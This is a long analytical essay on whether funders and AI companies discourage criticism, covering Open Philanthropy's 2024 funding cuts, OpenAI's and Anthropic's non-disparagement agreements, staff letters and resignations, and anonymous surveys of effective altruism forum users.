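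His announcement gave only one example of work that Good Ventures would not support: research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Readers had to work out the rest. One reader listed wild animal welfare, all work on invertebrates (including farmed shrimp) and gene editing. Oliver Habryka added parts of the rationality community (the people and projects around LessWrong). Open Philanthropy had stopped funding everything at his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, except LessWrong itself.

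Habryka was the most persistent critic in the thread. He said Open Philanthropy had refused to support his attempts to build grant programmes that other donors could use, and had discouraged them. He therefore considered Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how much the field now depended on it. Another commenter found it odd to blame one funder for not paying to distribute someone else's money. Moskovitz agreed with much of what Habryka said. He regretted the lost time, accepted much of the responsibility, and said he wanted more donors as much as Habryka did.

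Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about the reasons for the cuts. Habryka thought Moskovitz and Tuna were mainly protecting their reputation and avoiding things that seemed weird. Moskovitz kept objecting that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because grants also took up his energy and attention, caused him stress and used up his political influence. For example, Good Ventures gave a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial San Francisco district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin and the grant was for unrelated work, but many people in the city still held it against him. He no longer wanted to find out that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed.

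In another comment, Moskovitz blamed rationalists for making room for such people through "decoupling", the habit of judging an idea separately from its associations. He wrote that he couldn't control which norms the EA community chose, but "I can control whether I fuel it". So he was withdrawing money partly because of what a community allowed its members and guests to say. A grantee who wanted to host an unpopular speaker would therefore have reason to hesitate, even though this isn't punishment for criticising the funder.

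### Who objected, and what they had left to lose

The thread ran to more than 140 comments. Readers didn't heavily downvote Habryka, its main critic, and eleven of his shorter replies ended with scores between one and seven points. But Moskovitz's answers mostly scored in the dozens, and the most popular reached 95. Some readers probably upvoted him out of gratitude. Several people praised a billionaire for spending hours answering strangers, and one commenter pointed out that everyone else on Earth gave less than he did to the causes the commenter cared about.

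Habryka had already lost most of what this funder could take from him, which fits Ozzie Gooen's theory that outspoken critics have less to lose. But his criticism went well beyond his own grants. He told Moskovitz that he thought the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was quite bad for the world, and that he hoped they could still cooperate.

Gooen also took part, but more gently. He suspected that disagreements between the donors and Open Philanthropy's executives had changed its priorities without anyone explaining this in public. He wished staff would signal when that had happened, and offered to help improve communication. Gooen had earlier written that funders made him very nervous, but here he questioned the biggest one under his own name.

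Jason, a frequent commenter, worried that Good Ventures was leaving too fast, and compared its exit to a mass layoff, where workers get more notice because many will be looking for jobs at once. A user called conflictaverse, who wanted to keep their account anonymous, cited private conversations suggesting that some of Open Philanthropy's own leaders had also wanted the cuts. Conflictaverse believed staff had been told to drop the areas rather than find new donors for them. Berger replied that his announcement had twice invited other funders to get in touch.

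One person said they had never seen anyone but Habryka express frustration with Moskovitz. Jacob Eliosoff replied that grantees tended to lump Moskovitz, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy together as the source of the money, and that he had heard "so much frustration & disappointment" about Open Philanthropy over the years, along with a lot of praise. Both accounts could be true, especially if people complain more freely at parties than in public posts. Moskovitz also mentioned getting some complaints by direct message.

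When Gooen asked for more detail about particular decisions, Moskovitz refused. "The attitude in EA communities is 'give an inch, fight a mile'", he wrote. He said critics used any extra information to attack him, so he would "choose to be less legible instead". He was probably the only person in the thread who could write this without worrying about money, yet he too chose to hold back because of how people would react. Later he wrote that speaking up at all had been a mistake, then apologised for losing patience.

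By spring 2025 Moskovitz had deleted his forum account, and his old comments appeared as anonymous. Gaensbauer, in *Evan Gaensbauer's Shortform*, thought people might be reading too much into Moskovitz's departure, because other wealthy donors had always avoided the forum and still kept stable relations with the movement. That is reassuring about funding, but the departure still left grantees with one less place to ask Moskovitz what he would and wouldn't fund.

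### What Moskovitz conceded

In the June thread, Moskovitz asked Habryka to distinguish Open Philanthropy from the people who worked there. He said that many of them agreed with Habryka rather than with him, and that as far as he knew nobody had been fired over it. Relying on Habryka's account of how the staff felt, he then wrote, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't been aiming for this and would try to mitigate it.

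He was talking here about Open Philanthropy's own staff, not admitting that grantees were afraid of him. He also hadn't observed the effect himself. He explained that he didn't work from the office and trusted Habryka's impression more than his own. His concession therefore adds little to Habryka's word, except that he was the person best placed to deny it and chose not to.

If the staff were holding back, grantees could suffer without saying anything risky. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and Good Ventures decides whether to fund them. An employee who expects the donor to dislike a project may not recommend it, and the applicant will receive the same rejection as someone whose idea was bad. In a later podcast interview, Habryka argued that this was already happening. He said that from around mid-2023 or early 2024, a project had to be obviously harmless to Moskovitz's reputation because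 the staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out.

### Habryka's theory of hints

After the cuts, Habryka set out a broader theory in a long LessWrong comment. He called it speculation about behaviour that people had reason to disguise, and said he was confident of the broad trends but more likely than usual to be wrong.

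According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy now wanted grantees who would never embarrass it, didn't say weird or controversial things in public, and were unlikely to become its political opponents. He said it would never state these conditions, because doing so would be embarrassing, and that people who failed to "get the hint" would receive less and less money until they received none. He also thought the donor's ties to the Democratic Party ruled out policy work even slightly right of centre, and that criticising Anthropic was slightly riskier than criticising OpenAI.

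He also said the June announcement had misled people, who might expect an organisation to lose money only for its work in the areas Good Ventures was leaving. In practice, he wrote, certain associations could disqualify an organisation entirely, however good its other work was. He said several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed this to him. Moskovitz had said something similar in June, explaining that he couldn't evaluate everyone in the community individually and had needed to use broad strokes.

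Some of Habryka's examples were weak. He claimed that hardly any of the people who created the field could still get money from Open Philanthropy. One reader called this "just obviously false", because many of them worked at AI companies or in government and didn't need the money. Another objected to his including the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy had funded for years. Habryka replied that he meant the funder as it was at that time. He later added several exceptions to his comment.

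A second critic, who said their outlook was quite different from Habryka's, partly agreed with him. They didn't mind some political caution and thought Open Philanthropy was entitled to stop funding parts of the rationality community, but they found Habryka's description of the ideal grantee "pretty accurate". They reported a habit of checking in with people before saying or doing anything, and pressure on those close to the funder to "stay in line". They also said they had seen Open Philanthropy try to block or restrain people who wanted to explain the dangers of advanced AI to policymakers. They accepted that the funder might have had decent reasons, such as the inexperience of those people, and that some of its gatekeeping had probably prevented harm.

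Two critics with different politics noticed the same thing, which is better evidence than if only one had. It is still weak evidence of how common the thing is, because both had long followed the same disputes and the second was replying directly to the first.

### Muehlhauser's answer

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, replied to such claims on the EA Forum soon after the November 2024 US election. He wrote that the funder turned down the vast majority of opportunities for many reasons, and that most guesses he had heard about why it rejected particular ones were wrong. Often, he said, the staff thought the work was important but that they were the wrong people to fund it.

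He said that disagreement was "fine and normal", and that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it about the basic premises of its work on global catastrophic risks, including whether AI posed a risk on that scale. He also thought its grantees criticised AI companies too rarely, and he wanted more criticism of companies' reckless behaviour. His team had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from other donors in the past year, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had dropped.

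Jason noticed that Muehlhauser had carefully referred to what Open Philanthropy would recommend, and asked what Good Ventures would fund. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. But he said the restriction was far narrower than Habryka had claimed, and that his team had spent years looking for such projects and found few that were good enough. He added that money was available from other donors. Habryka replied that Muehlhauser wasn't meeting many of the people who could do this work, partly because of the two funders' earlier choices.

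Muehlhauser later posted a sample of staff and grantees criticising AI companies, but it included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. He corrected the mistake after Habryka asked about one of them. If the funder's own team can misidentify its grantees, an ordinary reader will have more trouble working out which critics depend on its money. Even when corrected, the sample doesn't show whether grantees hold back criticism of Open Philanthropy or its main donor, because a grantee can attack an AI company without annoying the donor.

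### What would settle the argument

Habryka and Muehlhauser disagreed less than it seemed. Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. His best guess was that this was "much less true" of Good Ventures, and that a public attack on Moskovitz could easily affect whether a recommended grant went through. The hundreds of dissenters Muehlhauser cited are strong evidence that funding didn't depend on agreement about AI. But we can't infer much from them about Habryka's narrower claim unless some of them criticised Moskovitz by name and then had their grants renewed.

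Moskovitz gave some support to the distinction when he told Habryka in June that he didn't sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement either. So even if its staff sincerely promised to ignore criticism, they couldn't promise that he would.

Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much a grantee could lose by offending Moskovitz. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, especially for his own team. Habryka offered to bet that the figure for 2024 was above 90 percent, counting only grants that other donors wouldn't have made anyway. He conceded that it might be much lower in AI governance. If Muehlhauser was right, a policy researcher whom Moskovitz disliked would have other donors to turn to.

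The obvious test would compare renewal rates for grantees who had publicly criticised Moskovitz or Good Ventures with those for similar grantees who hadn't, but it would need a lot of critics. If, hypothetically, 80 percent of quiet grantees but only 60 percent of critics were renewed, a researcher would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. There may not be 80 grantees who have ever criticised the donor by name. Those who have may also have the strongest records, and so could expect renewal anyway.

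Open Philanthropy's internal records would be more useful. They could show how often staff dropped a proposal because they expected the donor to object, and whether the expected objection was to the work, the applicant's associations or something the applicant had said. A few clear cases would strengthen Habryka's argument a lot, especially if the funder had praised a grantee's work and then dropped the grantee soon after a critical post.

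Lightcone lost its funding, and its leader, Habryka, was a loud critic. But Lightcone also belonged to a community that Moskovitz had decided to stop supporting, so it might well have lost the money even if Habryka had said nothing.

### The partial reversal, and Yudkowsky's question

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding research on digital minds, and would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, case by case. Open Philanthropy played down the change, since other donors were by then funding more of the work it recommended. The announcement did not mention invertebrates or the rationality community.

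People loudly criticised the 2024 cuts, and the donor later reversed some of them. This is evidence against the idea that he would never reconsider those subjects, although it is unclear from the announcement whether critics changed his mind. Even so, people who complained about the cuts could remain unfunded after their area regained funding.

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky raised an older grievance on the EA Forum. People had often asked him in private what he thought had gone wrong in effective altruism, and he felt guilty about answering where nobody could refute him. He therefore asked the forum to check one of his central beliefs. He believed that Open Philanthropy had long expected advanced AI to be decades away and unlikely to cause ruin, and that these mistaken beliefs had determined its grants. His main examples were Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which put human-level AI about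 30 years away, and Joe Carlsmith's report, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5 percent.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views were representative, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted money. This is his memory of a conversation, and every funder has premises. Still, it suggests how grantees might end up arguing within a funder's assumptions even if nobody forbade them to question those assumptions elsewhere.

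He wanted to know whether anyone who expected AI sooner, and thought it more dangerous, had been able to direct substantial money before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, not whether Open Philanthropy had tolerated dissent. He was prepared to believe that dissenters had given talks, posted on the forum and received party invitations. But he thought an institution can let people say almost anything and still ignore them. This complaint is serious, but it is closer to Matthew Dahlhausen's complaint about apathy than to one about self-censorship.

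Yudkowsky's accusation also covered researchers at Oxford, and the replies were strongest on that point. One commenter had asked staff at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 to plot when they expected human-level AI. Their eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034, much earlier than Cotra's forecast. Another commenter recalled that close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy had expected human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. But advisers don't approve grants, so neither reply addressed his question about money.

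Muehlhauser may be a partial counterexample. In a separate post he wrote that, going by his own reasoning alone, he had thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. Yudkowsky suspected that people in effective altruism spoke more mildly because of what they could say in polite company. Muehlhauser disagreed, and said he and Yudkowsky differed mostly over how confident anyone could be about a poorly understood technology. He wanted people who shared Yudkowsky's view to argue for it loudly and repeatedly. But his overall judgement, which gave weight to other people's opinions, had been more agnostic, and he didn't say whether he had based his grants on that judgement or on his own reasoning.

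## Criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic, and what their staff could not say

The disputes about Open Philanthropy uncovered no document in which a funder told a grantee to keep quiet, but in May 2024 a journalist obtained similar evidence about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its exit paperwork forbade departing employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or to mention the ban. LessWrong carried a lot of criticism of OpenAI at the time, but most of its readers did not know that the ban existed.

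### The exit agreements

A LessWrong post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, reproduced the main terms soon after the news broke. Employees promised not to make derogatory statements likely to harm OpenAI's reputation, to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", and to accept liability for all damages a breach might cause. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Kelsey Piper, who broke the story in Vox on 17 May, wrote that the shares were "likely worth millions of dollars" and that people who signed and then spoke out could also lose them (quoted in Willison, 2024).

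The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but it counted former staff rather than known signatures, and several people on the list reported that they had never signed. A commenter who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 pointed out that it was then a pure non-profit, so early employees had no equity to lose. Jacob Hilton argued that the post read one clause too broadly, and that OpenAI meant it only to stop people from taking its business relationships.

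Some signs of the ban appeared before the story came out. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in February 2024 and mentioned this on LessWrong. When someone asked why, he answered "no comment", and readers tried to work out what that implied. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left by mid-April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly once AI approached human level. He refused to sign the exit agreement, giving up equity that he estimated made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. He told LessWrong readers that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, but wasn't sure yet what he would say and was a bit scared of media attention.

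Even then, some readers didn't believe that OpenAI would threaten shares its staff had already earned. One reasoned that companies normally offer departing staff something extra for signing, so Kokotajlo was probably describing unvested equity, which people lose when they quit. The reader later added a correction, calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal". The guess had been sensible and well informed, but of the people who knew the answer, only someone who had refused to sign was free to correct it.

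After Piper's report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Vox then published leaked documents, which Gizmodo reported showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. On 23 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI released most former employees from the ban and promised not to cancel former employees' vested shares, whether or not they had signed. That promise would cover Kokotajlo.

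Some people stayed quiet even after their release. The employee from 2017 wanted to announce theirs, but noticed that the email lifted only the ban on criticism, not the promise to keep the agreement secret, so they said nothing until the company gave permission. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* therefore asked everyone who was free to speak to say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. At that point, only five people had publicly reported being released.

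### How much of the silence came from the contract

Beth Barnes signed the agreement when leaving OpenAI and went on to head research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Barnes could not remember the financial threat ever affecting a decision, and had assumed that the agreement didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Signing probably still had some effect, because Barnes wanted a personal reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would share confidential information.

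But Barnes also wrote that many researchers, Barnes included, had felt unable to share honest criticism of AI companies beyond a few trusted people. One reason was ordinary confidentiality, which covers almost anything an employee learns at work. Another was that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. Barnes also wrote that companies have informal power over critics, because a company can become less keen to collaborate with them, enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against them, or make life harder for their friends who still work there.

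Worrying about what a company will do to one's colleagues is fear, unlike keeping a promise or wanting to look neutral. Deleting a contract clause doesn't remove that fear. This is one person's account, but Barnes had signed the agreement and still thought other pressures mattered more.

OpenAI's exit agreements show only that a forum can carry abundant criticism of a company while possibly hundreds of the people who know it best are legally barred from joining in, and that readers may not notice their absence. The agreements are not evidence that grantees are afraid of Open Philanthropy. OpenAI put its penalty in writing, whereas a nervous grantee has to guess whether there is one. The agreements came to light because somebody could leak them, but a grantee who keeps quiet out of worry leaves no paperwork to leak.

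More former employees spoke after the releases. In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter from whistleblowers. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the accusations thin, because his only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The letter suggested that the signers could not say more because of other agreements. That may be true, but people with nothing more to say could make the same claim.

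In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a judge to let them comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that their detailed brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots. Anyone still bound by the old terms would have risked their shares by signing it. The lawsuit also gave them an occasion to speak, so we can't attribute the brief entirely to their release from those terms.

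### Anthropic's own clauses

In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also asked at least some employees to sign secret promises not to criticise it. He said he knew this from private information he couldn't share. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, replied in the thread that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the terms. Habryka replied that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade it.

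Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, then confirmed that he had signed such an agreement in return for a cash payment. After the thread began, he had asked Anthropic to release him, and it did so completely. Nanda didn't think the company had acted that badly, but he felt he had undervalued his freedom to speak.

The comparison with OpenAI is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. A commenter with a start-up reported that their two template severance letters, one from a top law firm and one from an investor, both contained the same two clauses. Someone who turned down a normal severance offer would lose perhaps a few weeks' or months' pay, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take away years of earnings. But Anthropic could have announced its change of policy in May, when people were discussing OpenAI's contracts, and it explained itself only after Habryka forced it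 to.

A current Anthropic employee said they had reread their contract and found no such ban. Another user pointed out that OpenAI's staff wouldn't have found one either, because the ban was in the paperwork for departing employees. So even a current employee answering honestly and under no pressure could give readers false reassurance.

The thread also reflects well on LessWrong, because a critic made a specific accusation against a powerful company, a co-founder answered, and at least one person regained the right to speak. But readers learned of the accusation from Habryka, who ran the site and had never worked for Anthropic. Whoever gave him the information had not posted it.

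### Critics of Anthropic and their possible future donors

Criticism of Anthropic has continued since then. An essay discussed in the EA Forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that the company promised to sound the alarm if AI proved hard to control, but has never explained what would make it stop building larger models. The essay also calls Anthropic's governance weak and opaque, and criticizes the severance clauses. A critical history of Anthropic's founders on the EA Forum says that many LessWrong authors still supported safety work at the company, while people raised concerns in "side-conversations" about its model releases and lobbying.

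An older dispute shows how such a conversation can become public. LessWrong users were arguing about whether Anthropic had once had a policy of not launching models that pushed the frontier of AI forward. Dustin Moskovitz, a billionaire, described what he had understood from the company. Another user then wrote that if Moskovitz saw no problem in talking about it, "I guess I should disclose" a long talk in October 2022 with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which had left the user with a similar impression. The user may simply have considered the talk private, so the earlier silence isn't clearly self-censorship. But the talk was relevant to a public argument, and readers learned of it only because Moskovitz had spoken first.

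Luke Muehlhauser wanted Open Philanthropy's grantees to criticise AI companies more, though Habryka thought criticising Anthropic was slightly riskier than criticising OpenAI. A newer worry is that if Anthropic's staff become major donors, the company and the funder will partly be the same people, and it could become risky to ask questions that used to be safe.

An EA Forum post from 2026 made this case at length. It said that people who had joined Anthropic out of concern about AI safety had become rich as the company grew, and were preparing to give to the organisations that are supposed to keep watch on it. Nobody would need to threaten these organisations, the post argued, because donors would naturally favour groups whose work was compatible with Anthropic carrying on, and groups that wanted it to slow down or stop would grow more slowly. The post described this as a risk to investigate,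 not a diagnosis, and named no group that had softened a finding.

The author also listed reasons for doubt. Anthropic employs thousands of people with different opinions, some of whom may fund its critics, and governments and older foundations are starting to pay for safety work. The author then made predictions for the next five years. If the worry is right, money from Anthropic shares should exceed 40 percent of funding for AI safety non-profits, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI companies should see below-average growth. It's useful that these predictions can be checked, but they concern where money goes rather than what people feel able to write. Groups that want a halt might get less because donors disagree with them. A better test of softening would compare what the same group wrote about Anthropic before and after it started hoping for a donation.

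The post scored 33 points and drew eleven comments. One commenter, who had read the forum almost daily for years, said that posts like it had appeared about once a month since FTX collapsed, typically got 20 to 50 upvotes, and almost never received an answer from anyone powerful. The commenter compared being an ordinary member to being handed "an unplugged controller" by an older brother. Another thought the author was being too kind, because nobody was forcing Anthropic to make things worse. The first commenter's complaint was that criticism made no difference, and neither commenter described being afraid to criticise the company.

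The author took some comfort from the discussion itself, as evidence that "the system isn't fully closed". That is fair, but people who don't expect money from Anthropic can discuss the danger freely even if those who do expect it censor themselves.

Since the share sale in November 2026, the money has been much closer to being available. One percent of what the co-founders have promised to give away would be more than twice what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025. Most employees cannot donate much until spring 2027. But a group planning its 2027 budget already has a reason to be tactful, even though no one at Anthropic has given it anything yet.

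There is a decent reply to this. Anthropic's donors would be many people instead of one couple, so offending one of them needn't be fatal, although seven co-founders with that much money could matter a great deal. McCandlish also ended his 2024 statement by asking people to "keep up the pressure on us". Some of the likely donors already agree publicly with much of the criticism, and a donor who admits that Anthropic has no solution to the problem would have little reason to punish a grantee for writing the same thing.

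### Speaking in numbers, on leaving and without a name

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures on the day it was published and later reached 1,171. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Some signers added comments under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

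Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and it asked nobody to slow down yet. The signers therefore hardly needed the protection that a thousand signatures would normally give them, because a company can't easily punish so many people. The letter is good evidence that employees can say in public that AI may be moving too fast, but it doesn't show what would happen to a thousand employees who signed a letter their chief executives disliked. The comments displayed most prominently on its page mostly blame competition between companies and countries, and don't single out the writer's own employer.

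Jacob Coxon went further in September. After three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026).

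Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Giving them up was a real sacrifice and made him more credible, because he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. But he lost the shares because he left early, and would have lost them even if he had said nothing. Kokotajlo, by contrast, already owned his equity, and OpenAI threatened to take it away because he wouldn't promise to stay silent.

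Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI while publicly accusing it of gambling with people's lives. Such an accusation could have put those shares at risk under the exit terms that OpenAI dropped in 2024. So a former employee can now speak on at least one subject with less to fear.

He fits Ozzie Gooen's theory that people speak when they have less to lose, since someone leaving the industry doesn't need another job in it. Still, he revealed no hidden scandal once he was free to speak. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later.

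Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, fits the theory much less well. He publicly replied to Coxon the next day that "Jacob is correct here", and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Fortune (2026), a second current employee also publicly confirmed some of what Coxon had said. Most earlier resignations of this kind were aimed at OpenAI.

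Hubinger's criticism is evidence against the view that staff at AI companies can't speak frankly. His frankness may be partly explained by the fact that he wasn't contradicting his boss. Later that month he quoted an essay by Amodei about slowing down and agreed that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. He also defended the company's intentions when he criticised its progress. A junior employee who said that Amodei himself was behaving recklessly would be taking a different risk.

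In November, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic did criticize the companies, but anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be safely released, and that some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers and employees also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

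OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Confidentiality, as well as fear of punishment, can explain this anonymity. Employees would have a duty not to describe unreleased models even if their managers welcomed every criticism. But confidentiality is a weaker explanation for anonymous complaints about executives, because employees can say whether they think their bosses care more about profit than safety without revealing any secrets. Coxon could sign an accusation of irresponsibility once he had quit. The people who told Mills much the same about their executives may have been afraid to sign it, or they may have stayed anonymous because they had discussed unreleased models in the same interview.

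## What people say when asked anonymously

The OpenAI and Anthropic employees who spoke to Mills anonymously said things they weren't saying in public. Such a gap is the most direct evidence of self-censorship, if fear caused it. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for a closely related gap, in which people choose to convey a preference that differs from the one they would express without social pressure. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his distinction between these public and private preferences, and Wikipedia's *Preference Falsification* traces the term to an article he published in 1987.

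A grantee who thinks a funder's strategy is bad but keeps quiet for fear of losing the grant is self-censoring, and looks to other people like someone with no opinion. A grantee who praises the strategy despite thinking it is bad is falsifying a preference, and looks like a supporter. An anonymous poll can reveal both, and effective altruists have run several.

### Opinions people would not voice in front of their peers

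In 2019 an EA Forum user posted an anonymous form asking people for opinions they would be reluctant to express in front of a group of their peers. The question came from an essay by Paul Graham, a programmer and investor, who argued that people with no such opinions probably just think what they're told. Anyone with the link could answer, even more than once. The form received at least 120 responses, all of them public.

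Many of the anonymous answers were about causes or ethics. Three respondents said the effective altruism movement should consider reducing abortions as a cause, and another said chickens don't really matter. Other respondents criticised organisations. One thought the Centre for Effective Altruism had been bad for the movement and might be better off disbanded.

The anonymous response most relevant to funders accused the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI safety work among other things, of giving money to friends, or to an applicant who was sleeping with one of the decision-makers. Oliver Habryka, who helped run the fund, drew attention to the accusation. He said he knew of nothing like it and offered to investigate in full confidence if the writer had evidence. Nobody in the thread produced any, but the accusation led other commenters to argue openly and at length about how grantmakers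 should disclose personal relationships. One recalled that Open Philanthropy had reported in 2016 that some of its advisers lived with people they were evaluating.

One commenter, who worked at an EA organisation, objected that many of the supposedly taboo opinions weren't taboo. Effective altruists already argued in public about whether utilitarianism was false and whether polyamory was a good idea. Another listed opinion was that mental health should be a priority, and Michael Plant, who held it, was then on a speaking tour of EA events across the Far East. The commenter had publicly criticised a charity evaluator without apparent harm, and thought that people lost standing for bad arguments rather than for strange conclusions. Another commenter had applied for a fellowship at the Centre for Effective Altruism with a proposal to research ways of reducing abortions, and had been invited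 to join.

These counterexamples make it hard to believe that everyone who held these opinions would have suffered for voicing them. But an invited speaker with a prepared case is in a different position from a newcomer at a party. Another commenter replied that it was fine to say "I'm a utilitarian" in front of effective altruists, but saying the opposite meant defending yourself to a room full of people with philosophy degrees. The commenter, who had never studied philosophy, found that scary.

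A third commenter, borrowing an idea from Scott Alexander, argued that how silenced an opinion is depends on the share of its believers who defend it in public, not on how many do. The objector, unpersuaded, replied that effective altruists were unusually open to arguments for unfashionable positions. The same commenter also argued that any movement needs to know what its members believe but won't say publicly. The objector, whose colleagues had already passed the poll around, agreed that this was a good point in its favour but still thought it did more harm than good, because some of the responses were offensive and outsiders would blame the whole movement for them.

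The objector also thought that people who represent a movement should sometimes withhold an opinion for its sake. Someone who does this out of loyalty, without expecting a penalty, isn't self-censoring in the sense used here, but the opinion still goes unstated.

Critics also questioned who had answered the poll. People on hostile discussion boards had found the link, and one response called effective altruism "a waste of money and time", which seems unlikely to have come from a member afraid to speak openly. Several answers were worded so similarly that one reader suspected repeat entries. Another reader went through all the responses and found less abuse than an anonymous poll open to trolls might have attracted.

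Even if all the answers were sincere and came from different people, they would show that some people are reluctant to voice their opinions, but not how many. The form asked for opinions people were reluctant to voice, so anyone without one had no reason to fill it in. A hundred honest respondents would be 1 percent of 10,000 readers, or 20 percent of 500, and nobody knows how many people saw the form. The most worried people may also have not answered because they didn't trust it.

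### Time, high standards and fear

The forum's own survey had many more respondents. In August 2023 its team collected 609 valid responses about how people used the site, and Cheng (2024) published them in *Data from the 2023 EA Forum user survey*. The sample leaned towards committed members, with 79 percent reporting considerable or high engagement with effective altruism, compared with 49 percent in a broader survey of the movement. Analysts at Rethink Priorities therefore reweighted the answers by gender, engagement, and how often people visited, posted and commented.

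None of the published questions was about reluctance to post. The closest evidence comes from a random selection of free-text answers, which ChatGPT rewrote in a neutral style to hide who wrote them. One respondent valued the forum but had no time to write. Another had considered posting but felt they had nothing worthwhile to add. A third respondent strongly disagreed with mainstream ideas in the movement and still found the community welcoming. None of the selected answers mentioned fear of a funder, but there were only about a dozen, and respondents weren't asked about it.

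One respondent said the most useful thing about the forum was reading people's posting histories, especially when evaluating them for grants. So at least one person who assesses applicants does read their old posts, as nervous applicants imagine. Having their posts read could easily help an applicant. Among respondents who had posted, 6.8 percent said the forum had led to a job offer, against 2.6 percent of those who had neither posted nor commented. But people who post also apply for more jobs, and most posts don't criticize an employer or funder.

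Cheng also reported that about 13,700 people used the forum while logged in during the year to September 2023, and that 4,400 of them commented. Most readers of any forum say nothing, so a grantee's silence needs no special explanation.

In *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum?*, Pinsent (2024) asked people for their reasons through an anonymous form and a public thread. The form received 20 responses in four days, and all of them gave a reason for being reluctant or unable to write, which is unsurprising given the title. Pinsent sorted the reasons in *This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum* (2024) and separated "too time-consuming" from "lack of time". The first suggests that the forum's standards are high, and the second only that the respondent is busy. One respondent blamed the karma system and said they would write "often and happily, instead of seldom and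 begrudgingly" if votes didn't affect voting power.

People who replied in the public thread mostly described discomfort. One found every post stressful, felt each downvote more than any praise, and had abandoned several short drafts because answering every possible objection would take ten times the work. Another complained that readers downvoted unusual ideas early and without explanation, and that a similar post by a well-known member would later do well. The forum's content manager had expected users to attack ideas, but found that they usually downvoted weak posts quietly and saved harsher comments for organisations. A prolific poster had a good job elsewhere and needed nothing from anyone in effective altruism, which is consistent with Ozzie Gooen's theory about who speaks up.

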